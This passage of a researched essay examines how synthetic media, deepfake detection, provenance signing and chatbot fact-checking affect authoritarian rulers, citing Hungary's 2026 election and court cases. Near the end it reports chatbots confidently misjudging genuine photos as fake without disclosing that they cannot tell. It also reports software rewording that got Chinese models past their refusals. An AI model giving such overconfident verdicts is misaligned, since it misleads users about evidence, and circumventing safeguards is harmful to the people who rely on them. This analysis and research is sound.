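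Accurate information doesn't help a ruler if nobody dares to deliver it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but worsens the consequences of losing power later. The dictator then chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. The model doesn't include fakes, but a ruler whose advisers already filter the news has fewer ways to notice when the public data are wrong.

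### AI in the opposition's hands

Opponents of these regimes can use synthetic media to protect themselves. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the government arrested protesters and journalists. Reporters joined opposition marches disguised as ordinary participants, and some had to contact their editors every 20 minutes, according to CPJ's *In post-election Venezuela, journalist jailings reach record high, media goes underground* (2024).

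A group of independent outlets responded by hiding their reporters behind two AI-generated news presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"). The Colombian organisation Connectas led the project, called Operación Retuit. Connectas director Carlos Huertas told Reuters that AI would be the "face" of the reporting so that journalists in the country would be safer (*Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown*, 2024). Real journalists wrote the scripts, and about 20 news sites shared the four-minute programme on social media, NPR reported (Rueda, 2024).

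The presenters were openly artificial, so the programme relied on viewers' trust in the news sites that shared it rather than on passing the presenters off as people. The year before, government-sponsored campaigns had used AI presenters to spread false news, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024).

AI presenters protected the people who would otherwise have read the news on camera, but not those who had to go to the marches. Anonymity also makes it harder to convince suspicious viewers, because no well-known presenter vouches for the report in person. The government could also copy an AI presenter such as El Pana and make him say anything.

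Chatbots may threaten censors in a different way. Ben Dubow argued in an essay for CEPA, an American think tank, that they are harder to control than search engines. A search engine links to existing pages, which a government can block, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, drawing on training data that come largely from countries with a free press. In reply to a question the censor never anticipated, it might mention the Tiananmen massacre or call Russia's "special military operation" a war. People who rely on a chatbot for everyday tasks may also trust it more than they trust strangers on social media.

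Dubow wrote when ChatGPT was new, but Beyer notes in *An Ambivalent Alliance* that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had already found ways to block it. China was also drafting rules that would make companies submit a security assessment before releasing a model to the public.

Governments can pressure local developers too. In April 2023 the Russian lawmaker Sergey Mironov complained that Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from Russia's largest bank, produced gloomy pictures when he asked for the letter Z, a symbol of support for the invasion of Ukraine. Users later noticed that the request "Z Patriot" repeatedly produced the same muscular men with the symbol. Beyer infers that the developers had replaced generated pictures with prepared ones. The change was crude and covered only a few requests, which partly supports Dubow's point that it is hard to anticipate everything.

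Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships?*, contrasts this hope with the opposite possibility, that AI will remove the limits on what a dictatorship can make people do. Dubow's argument is strongest where citizens can still access a foreign model, because the state has much more influence over the answers they get when they can't.

### Hungary's 2026 election

After sixteen years governing Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party used AI-made attack material on a larger scale than any other ruling party in the European Union had attempted. It lost the election of 12 April 2026 to TISZA, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. TISZA won 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of 199 seats, against 36.3 percent and 52 seats for the governing alliance, according to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*.

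Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, catalogued the videos for Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute. These are some of the most prominent ones from Fidesz and its allies:

| What the video shows | First posted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon attack on TISZA | 10 October 2025 | 28 million |
| Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | 17 October 2025 | 7.4 million |
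| Magyar and a former army chief dragging a young man from his home to be a soldier | 31 October 2025 | 10 million |
| Ukraine's President Zelensky watching people who use TISZA's phone app | November 2025 | 10 million |
| European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen telling Magyar to drive towards war and higher taxes | 28 November 2025 | 9.2 million |
| A "TISZA Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | December 2025 | 17 million |
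| A girl waiting for her father, whose captors execute him in a war | 18 February 2026 | 1.5 million on two pages by 10 March |

View counts include repeat viewings, so they exaggerate how many people saw each video. The Santa Claus video had 17 million views in a country of 8.1 million registered voters, and according to advertising records it reached at least 1.9 million people. Much of the reach came from paid ads. Meta and Google had stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union that autumn, but Fidesz's allies got many AI videos past Meta's filters, often for long enough to reach hundreds of thousands of users.

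Some of this material was deceptive. In October 2025 Orbán's campaign chief posted a video in which Magyar seemed to announce pension cuts in words that other people had said. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reports that public television news showed part of an AI-made street interview about TISZA's supposed tax plans without saying that the reporter, interviewee and street did not exist.

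Other videos were openly artificial. Orbán wrote under one that it was "only the work of artificial intelligence" for now but could become reality after the election, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*. BBC's *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years* reports that the execution video was also labelled as AI-made. Most of the campaign aimed to frighten people into believing one story, that a TISZA government would take Hungary into the war in Ukraine. It is therefore much better evidence on whether cheap fakes help a ruler persuade than on whether they help by spreading doubt.

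The fakes did not persuade enough people. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Political Capital found that 78 percent of government supporters accepted the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62 percent of all Hungarians rejected it.

The videos did create uncertainty. In a telephone poll of 1,000 adults in late March, 73 percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made or manipulated. Of those, 52 percent had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed one and later learned that it was fake. Among TISZA supporters, 88 percent reported seeing such videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them or recognised fewer.

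That uncertainty did not keep Fidesz in power, and general suspicion may have hurt the party. A week before the election, Serbian authorities found an explosive device near a pipeline that carries Russian gas to Hungary. Most undecided voters and 18 percent of Fidesz voters dismissed the incident as staged. They may have been right, and they may have been reacting more to years of warnings about Ukraine than to AI. Either way, Fidesz could not rely on a security scare to win over people who did not already support it.

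AI probably did not cause the defeat. By June 2025, months before the videos in the table, 53 percent of Hungarians considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44 percent for Orbán. The videos did not reverse the trend against Orbán, but without a comparable country that had no such campaign, nobody can say whether they limited Fidesz's losses or added to them.

In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues name the public's rejection of AI manipulation as a key reason for the campaign's limited success, citing the 90 percent of respondents who called such manipulation in politics entirely unacceptable. But a share that large must include most of Fidesz's own voters, who supported the party anyway, so disapproving of the method does not necessarily change how people vote.

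Other explanations for Orbán's defeat are stronger. He faced a credible challenger for the first time, and TISZA campaigned on living standards, healthcare and corruption, which voters could judge from experience. Magyar warned supporters about smears before they appeared. The advertising ban also reduced Fidesz's advantage, since its side had accounted for 87 percent of political ad spending on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. Fidesz still published two to three times as much as TISZA on some platforms, but its posts drew less engagement. Tech Policy Press' *Orbán’s Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick* warns against treating one election result as a verdict on disinformation.

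Fidesz may also have misled itself. Pollsters close to the government kept reporting large Fidesz leads, and one of the party's politicians admitted afterwards, "We deceived ourselves." Social Europe's *Orbán’s propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* (2026) argues that the party had become better at telling Hungarians what to believe than at learning what they believed. Independent polls showing Magyar ahead were public, so the leadership did not face the shortage of data that Yang describes. It seems to have preferred the more flattering account.

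### Which regimes gain and which lose

General doubt is most dangerous to a ruler who depends on a reputation for competence and still has to win elections. Orbán needed a majority to believe that he alone could protect them, and he could not create that belief by making them distrust everyone. Voters could also judge prices and hospitals for themselves, and fakes about Brussels and Kyiv had to outweigh that experience. The risk is greatest in what Guriev and Treisman call informational autocracies, particularly where a credible opponent can run.

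For most of the year, it may not matter to a government that citizens ignore official messages. But in a war or an epidemic, when it needs them to obey, many people can die if they don't, and the government then looks incompetent as well as dishonest. A state with a large police force can make people leave one district, but it can't do this quickly everywhere if they think the order is fake.

Doubt also makes it harder for a regime to mobilise its people. Those who think every side lies may stay away from a protest, but they have just as little reason to volunteer for a war or defend the government against a coup. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, much of Bashar al-Asad's army did not fight, and his government fell in less than two weeks. Fear, poverty and the weakness of his foreign allies may explain this better than doubt does, but years of public passivity had not made people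 willing to defend him.

Cheap fakes are most likely to help rulers who need little from the public except that it stay at home. These rulers have loyal security forces, income that doesn't depend on popular cooperation, and no election they could lose. They benefit from doubt about who ordered a killing, and it does them little harm if people also doubt their growth figures. But even they need officers and officials to believe some things, such as that the ruler is alive and will be able to pay them next month.

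Many governments fall into more than one of these groups. Iran's rulers could benefit from doubt about the protesters their forces killed in January 2026, but doubt could hurt them weeks later, when they needed people to believe that an American strike had killed children in Minab. A ruler who wanted only the benefit would have to keep people uncertain about inconvenient evidence while giving them a reliable way to recognise the state's own messages.

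## Proving that footage is real, and who controls the proof

A ruler's critics also need a reliable way to show that their evidence is genuine, because journalists and judges can hold an official responsible for a killing only if they can establish that the footage of it is real. Investigators can check footage in four main ways: comparing it with the place it shows and with other recordings, running it through an AI detector, looking for a watermark, or checking a signed record of the file's origin. Anyone can do some of these checks, but others require a company's cooperation.

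### Places, shadows and second cameras

To geolocate footage, an investigator picks out fixed features, such as a minaret or a bend in the road, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images and older photographs. Shadows can then narrow down the time. An object's height divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so if a 10-metre lamp post casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. At a known place on a known date, the sun reaches that height at most twice, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon.

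Anybody with the same pictures can check a claim about where and when they were taken. Investigators of the MH17 disaster used photographs and videos from eastern Ukraine to trace the route of the Buk missile launcher. Russia's Defence Ministry said in 2018 that videos of the launcher were forgeries, but a forger would have had to produce consistent recordings of the same vehicle from several towns. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the people on board the aircraft.

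Geolocation can't help with a close-up of a body in a bare room. It is also less reliable than in 2014, because a video generator can start from a photograph of a real street and add events that never happened there. A second, independent recording helps to rule that out, but an internet shutdown can prevent people from sharing it. Verification also takes skill and time. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a Deepfake Rapid Response Force that helps journalists and human rights defenders verify disputed recordings, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025).

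### AI detectors

A detector is a model, trained on real and generated files, that takes in a recording and returns a score. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a commercial detector rated a video of a police officer rescuing a bear cub 92.7 percent likely to be AI-generated.

Such scores are easy to misread. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes rules for US federal courts, collected several articles on the problem in its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). One points out that a detector may rate a video 86 percent likely to be fake without accounting for the possibility that compression or uneven lighting produced the same traces. In another, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel writes that detectors can do well in the laboratory, but their accuracy drops sharply on compressed and reposted files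 and on files made with unfamiliar techniques. Protest footage has usually passed through several phones and apps before a journalist sees it.

Even a good detector can mislead when most footage is genuine. Suppose 1 in 20 clips from a massacre is fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. Of 1,000 clips, it will flag 45 fakes and about 48 real ones. A government could then truthfully announce that a detector had flagged a recording, even though that recording is slightly more likely to be real than fake.

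General-purpose chatbots are much worse at this. In a NewsGuard test that the committee also reprinted, Grok failed to recognise 95 percent of videos from OpenAI's Sora generator as AI-generated once the visible watermark was removed, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent.

Detection may not improve. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said at the committee's October 2026 meeting that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Brinsa notes that Anderson works on provenance, the main alternative to detection, and treats her remark as an informed prediction rather than a proof.

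### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to its own output. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes a picture in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Lead Stories put an image from the bear video into OpenAI's Verify tool, which found a SynthID watermark, showing that the video came from OpenAI's tools. The watermark is much stronger evidence than a score of 92.7 percent.

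But the absence of a detectable watermark is very weak evidence that a clip is real, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or try to remove it. Suppose half of all clips on some subject are fake. If three-quarters of the fakes have a detectable watermark, the chance that a clip without one is fake falls from 50 to 20 percent. If only a tenth of the fakes have one, it falls only to 47 percent. Watermarks therefore help identify fakes made by careless forgers and by people who never meant to deceive anyone, but a competent propaganda office can avoid them.

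Companies also run separate checking tools. Lead Stories quotes Google's warning that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI tools, although other companies have adopted the SynthID watermark. A fact-checker may have to try each company's tool in turn, and still learn nothing about a file from a model that adds no watermark.

A watermark can help discredit a real photograph. It shows that an AI tool processed the file, but not how much the tool changed. Anyone could use an AI editor to brighten a genuine picture of a shooting, circulate the watermarked copy, and cite the watermark as proof that the shooting never happened.

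### Signed records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that says where it came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works in four steps:

- The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
- It puts the hash into a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key.
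- Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry for each set of changes.
- A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If the file no longer matches the record, the check fails.

A valid record shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. Daniel points out that someone can photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor, and the camera will record it as a new photograph. Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

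Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined the C2PA or related efforts, but Daniel wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence had no provenance data. Viewers also don't always see the provenance records that do exist. When The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a provenance record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin, and they had to open the description to find it.

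A missing provenance record is therefore weak evidence that footage is fake, just as a missing watermark is weak evidence that it is real. Watermarks can identify some fakes and signed records can help verify some real footage, but a typical clip from a protester's phone has neither.

That could change in a way that hurts people without the right equipment. Suppose half of all pictures of an event are real and no fake has a valid record. If 5 percent of real pictures have a record, a picture without one is still 49 percent likely to be real. If 90 percent have one, that falls to 9 percent. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, warns in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) that jurors may doubt genuine evidence from people who can't afford a camera with C2PA, which she prices at $9,000. Since 2025, some phones, such as Google's Pixel 10, have also had the technology,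 which lowers the cost but makes a missing record look more suspicious. A careful juror would ask whether the witness's phone could have made a record.

### Deepfake claims in court

In 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla crashed in California with its Autopilot driving system on. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about past statements, including a 2016 interview in which he said Teslas could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes, but they did not say that the recording of the interview was fake.

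Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" in April 2023 because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by saying a recording might be fake. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. The parties settled a year later.

Other courts have rejected unsupported claims of fakery. In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction that rested partly on a video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). Police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence offered well-known examples of deepfakes but no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says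 About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that an Ontario court similarly rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

To have a recording admitted in a US federal court, the side offering it currently needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a rule, 901(c), for disputes over AI fakes. Anyone who called an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouched for it would not usually be enough, since a good fake can fool witnesses.

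In May 2026 the committee decided that the rule was not needed yet, but planned to keep a draft ready. It had few examples to consider. In a survey that January, only 15 of 931 federal judges said anyone had challenged a recording before them as a deepfake. Five of those 15 wanted the rules changed, compared with 55 percent of judges with no such experience, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. The committee heard from technical experts in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence.

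The survey counted challenges, so it would have missed any fakes that nobody noticed. It did find a Texas case in which an informant's false recordings led to an innocent person's indictment. The truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings.

The law professor Edward Cheng argues that no new rule is needed, because jurors will learn how common fakes are and trust recordings less. In its notes on his essay, the committee objects that jurors would then discount genuine and fake videos alike, and that liars could routinely exploit this. The earlier example of the police killing supports the objection, because common fakes made even a genuine video less convincing.

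The draft rule would protect genuine footage against an unsupported claim that it is fake, but it might not protect footage that lacks a record of its origin and handling. The committee's legal adviser has proposed a list of eight facts that could justify a challenge, including missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the absence of the original. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. A video that a frightened witness sent through a messaging app could easily have several of the other faults and still be real.

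These courts were able to reject weak claims because judges could demand evidence from both sides and order powerful people to testify. A ruler who controls the judges does not face that risk at home. Evidence may still help in a foreign or international court, as it did for the families of those killed on MH17.

Officials in democracies can also cite deepfakes as a reason to release less footage. The US federal judiciary's policymaking body cited them in 2026 when it opposed two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. Keeping cameras out would give forgers less material, but it would also leave the public with fewer genuine recordings to compare with a fake.

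### Who may label a file under Chinese and European law

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires AI services to put a hidden label in each generated file, containing the provider's name or code and a content number. Many kinds of content also need a visible label. Companies including DeepSeek and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced measures to comply, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

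Platforms must check the files people post and sort them into three groups. If a file has a hidden label, the platform tells viewers it is AI-generated. If it has no hidden label but the user has declared it AI-generated, the platform says it may be. If it has neither, but the platform detects a visible label or "other traces" of AI, the platform must mark it as suspected. The platform must also write its finding into the file's metadata, where it can stay with the file when it is shared.

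A Chinese platform can therefore cast official doubt on a recording without proving that it is fake. The rules set no standard of accuracy for this judgement and no procedure for appeal, though they forbid using improper labels to harm other people's rights. The internet regulator and the police, who help enforce the rules, could press a platform to mark genuine footage of a protest as suspected. Deleting the footage would often be simpler, so the label would be more useful when footage had already spread too widely to delete.

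The rules also help the state find people. Users can get generated content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep logs for at least six months. That might deter fraud, but it would also make publishing an AI-made satire of an official risky.

The European Union puts most of the duty on those who make or use the AI. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated content, and those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI did not change the substance of these duties. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives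 the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that content published before the duties began needs no label.

Article 50 doesn't require platforms to mark other people's files as suspected. A European regulator would have to establish that a file was a deepfake before punishing someone for failing to disclose it, and the accused could challenge the decision in court. The two systems do overlap, however. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, so they too may label a file on their own judgement. The AI Act also exempts some law enforcement uses of deepfakes from disclosure, so even in Europe the state does not always have to label its own.

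### Laws against fakes used on critics

Governments can punish people for spreading fakes without a technical test. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. That December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha. In effect, the court treated the Defence Ministry's denial as the truth. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, had already received a seven-year prison sentence under the same law after he criticised the war at a council meeting.

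Turkey passed a law in October 2022 that punishes false information with up to three years in prison. Two months later Sinan Aygül became the first journalist jailed pending trial under it. He had posted an allegation that police officers and soldiers were among the men who had sexually abused a girl, then withdrawn it and apologised for not checking it with the authorities. His report may have been wrong, but a law that imprisons reporters for such mistakes also discourages accurate reports about the police.

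None of these cases involved AI. Russian and Turkish prosecutors relied on broad definitions of falsehood and on courts that seldom defy the government. A labelling system would give such prosecutors something that looked like scientific evidence, but their record suggests they don't need it.

Laws aimed specifically at AI fakes can also threaten critics in a democracy, but independent courts can stop these laws from being used that way. California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes in 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom said that a parody video of Kamala Harris should be illegal. The video's creator sued, and a federal judge struck both laws down in 2025. In New Hampshire, a jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) uses the case to show how hard it is to prove that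 AI made a file. This difficulty protects defendants where prosecutors have to prove their case.

### What a record can reveal about the person filming

The details that make a recording credible can also identify the person who made it. WITNESS warned in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* that governments could use authentication tools for surveillance, and that people might be less likely to believe footage from those who could not safely use the tools. Police could use the precise time, location and device in a record to trace a video of a shooting to the phone that filmed it.

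Design can reduce this danger. The C2PA standard doesn't require a photographer's name, and Google's Pixel 10 signs each photograph with a different key so that outsiders can't use the signatures to link a person's pictures to each other. These features limit only what the record itself reveals about the person filming. The police can still work out where a camera stood from the angle of the picture, or search the phones of people who were there.

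The most reliable way to check a picture may also be the most dangerous. When a picture's authenticity is seriously disputed, Daniel recommends examining the device that took it, because its logs, neighbouring photographs and message databases are hard to fake together. A citizen of a democracy can hand a phone to a court-appointed expert, but an Iranian who filmed the security forces in January 2026 could not safely give one to anyone who answered to those forces. The phone might also contain the names of other people at the protest.

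### Whether proof restores accountability

Verification has most clearly helped to hold someone responsible when outsiders could repeat the work. The MH17 investigators compared many recordings with one another and with the places they showed, and fact-checkers confirmed the Minab photographs in a similar way. A state can obstruct this kind of proof by cutting off the internet, but can't easily take control of it, because no single organisation controls all the cameras, roads and shadows that investigators compare.

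Watermarks and signed records depend on a few companies. A generator's owner decides who may use the detector for its watermark. The C2PA keeps a list of the certificates that software should trust, which affects which cameras' signatures are accepted. The companies' power is limited while so little footage has a signed record, but it will grow if newspapers and courts come to expect one. A government could then pressure the companies, or give its own press offices cameras that sign their footage and treat every unsigned clip from the street as suspect.

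A signature would still not make a distrusted government believable. A signed record might have shown that President Bongo's address in Gabon came from a real camera, but not that he was well enough to govern. Signed records are more likely to help a state against its critics if the public forgets that footage without one may still be real. Courts and newspapers can reduce that risk by accepting other proof from people who had no safe way to sign what they filmed.

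## Doubt and the concentration of power around advanced AI

Few people will ever check a video by measuring a shadow or inspecting a signed record. Asking a chatbot whether the video is real is much easier, which gives influence to the company that runs the chatbot and to any government that can pressure the company. Doubt might also help people who control powerful AI deny misusing it, and might leave the public less able to resist a coup or a slow loss of its own influence. Good evidence supports parts of the argument about chatbots, but the rest is mostly reasoning about things that have not happened yet.

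### Asking a chatbot what is real

Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In their experiment on 1,592 Americans, chatbots' fact checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies.

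Most of these requests are about claims rather than footage. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 5 percent of the requests Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic. The true share is probably higher, because their search left out "is this real", a phrase many people would use to ask about a video.

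Grok typically replied within a minute, but only 30 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had to trust the answer or look for evidence themselves. However, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that many of the replies reach few people.

Chatbots have called genuine photographs fake, the mistake that would most help a government accused of a crime. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and one version of ChatGPT did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that news agencies would have published such a striking scene, although Reuters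 had published it.

Chatbots also accept fakes as real. In the NewsGuard test described earlier, which used 20 Sora videos and asked two questions about each, they failed to identify most of the videos without a watermark as AI-made. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) counted refusals to answer as failures, so not every failure was a wrong answer. But the chatbots seldom warned users that they could not detect AI-made content. When asked about an invented arrest of a six-year-old by an American immigration officer, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported it. AFP (2025) found that Gemini also said a protest picture made by Google's own AI was real.

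These errors matter more in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how X users turned to Grok as fake footage of strikes spread. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims it was about to check, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so its results don't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a channel for developers, and Google said it retested the same claims on Gemini's website, which debunked them.

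Only one of the errors Full Fact listed was a chatbot calling genuine footage AI-generated, but most of Full Fact's questions were about false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to make that mistake.

They seem to handle written propaganda better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and found that they did surprisingly well. But chatbots can still reject unexpected news that is true. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, some chatbots denied it, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026).

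Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the political problem would remain, because people who find a chatbot reliable on most subjects have more reason to believe it on the few where somebody has interfered.

Party loyalty limits this influence, at least in the United States. People who asked Grok for fact checks were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them. A chatbot with a politically prominent owner may therefore mostly convince people who already like the owner.

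### Who decides what a chatbot will say

In May 2025 Grok began promoting a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa that its owner, Elon Musk, had helped to popularise. His company, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) discusses this case alongside pressure from governments. An American executive order of July 2025 stops federal agencies from buying models that incorporate ideas such as "unconscious bias". China requires all its generative AI models to respect "core socialist values". The American order covers only government purchases, but a company might prefer to change its model for everybody rather than maintain two versions.

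*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes three stages at which developers can shape a model's answers. They can remove material from the data the model learns from, train the model further to prefer some answers and refuse others, or control it with hidden instructions and filters while it runs. Companies use these methods to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb, for example, but the same methods can also stop a model from discussing a massacre.

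Chinese regulators already use them in this way. According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of those it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Filters can also act after a model has answered. Journalists watched one Chinese chatbot replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

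Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether such political priorities show up in models' behaviour. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

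| Type of request | Chinese models (%) | American models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Activity in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Activity in a fictional place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Organising other people | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6 | 0.5 |

The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. In the models of protest described earlier, a regime's survival depends on whether people can coordinate, so a worried ruler would want a chatbot to refuse requests to organise people, even in the government's favour.

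However, the study doesn't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. Training data or general caution could have contributed, and American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller when the requests were in Chinese, partly because the models then often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright. Evasive answers made up 23 percent of the total in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

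More importantly for doubt, Liu and colleagues tested whether models would help with politics, not whether they would judge footage honestly. A model that refuses to help doesn't tell the user anything false. The research shows that owners and governments can shape models' answers and that those answers can change beliefs, but it doesn't document a government making a chatbot call genuine footage fake.

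Users can also get around many of the restrictions. Liu and colleagues used software to reword English requests that Chinese models had refused, and the models then complied in 74.5 percent of cases. These results are preliminary, but they support the earlier point that censors have difficulty controlling chatbots. Claude and Gemini resisted rewording much better, which supports Ball and Hackemann's warning. If censors adopted the most robust safeguards, their restrictions would be harder to evade too.

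Ball and Hackemann still oppose stopping alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, because this research prevents serious harm. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, since a government can simply ban foreign models and courts in democracies can block censorship. The cases they document show that censors use alignment methods, but their claim that further progress will give censors more power is a prediction.

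Restrictions could also spread abroad with the models. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai together accounted for 4 percent of use on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, in January 2025 and 21 percent in June 2026. A foreign company running its own copy of a model would get any restriction built into the model itself, but not one the developer added only to its own online service. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kind applied.

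### Denying that AI was misused

Outsiders usually learn about the misuse of AI from leaked messages, screenshots, incident reports or recordings. All of these are now easier to forge, so the people they implicate may find them easier to deny. A chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and its owner can change the chatbot overnight, so someone who publishes a screenshot of a damaging answer may be unable to reproduce it.

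There is little evidence that such denials work. The closest case is the Tesla lawsuit, in which the judge rejected the company's argument about deepfakes of Musk. In the American experiments on the liar's dividend, calling a written report misinformation worked hardly better than simply denying it. Most evidence of AI misuse is written, so synthetic media may add little to the protection liars already had.

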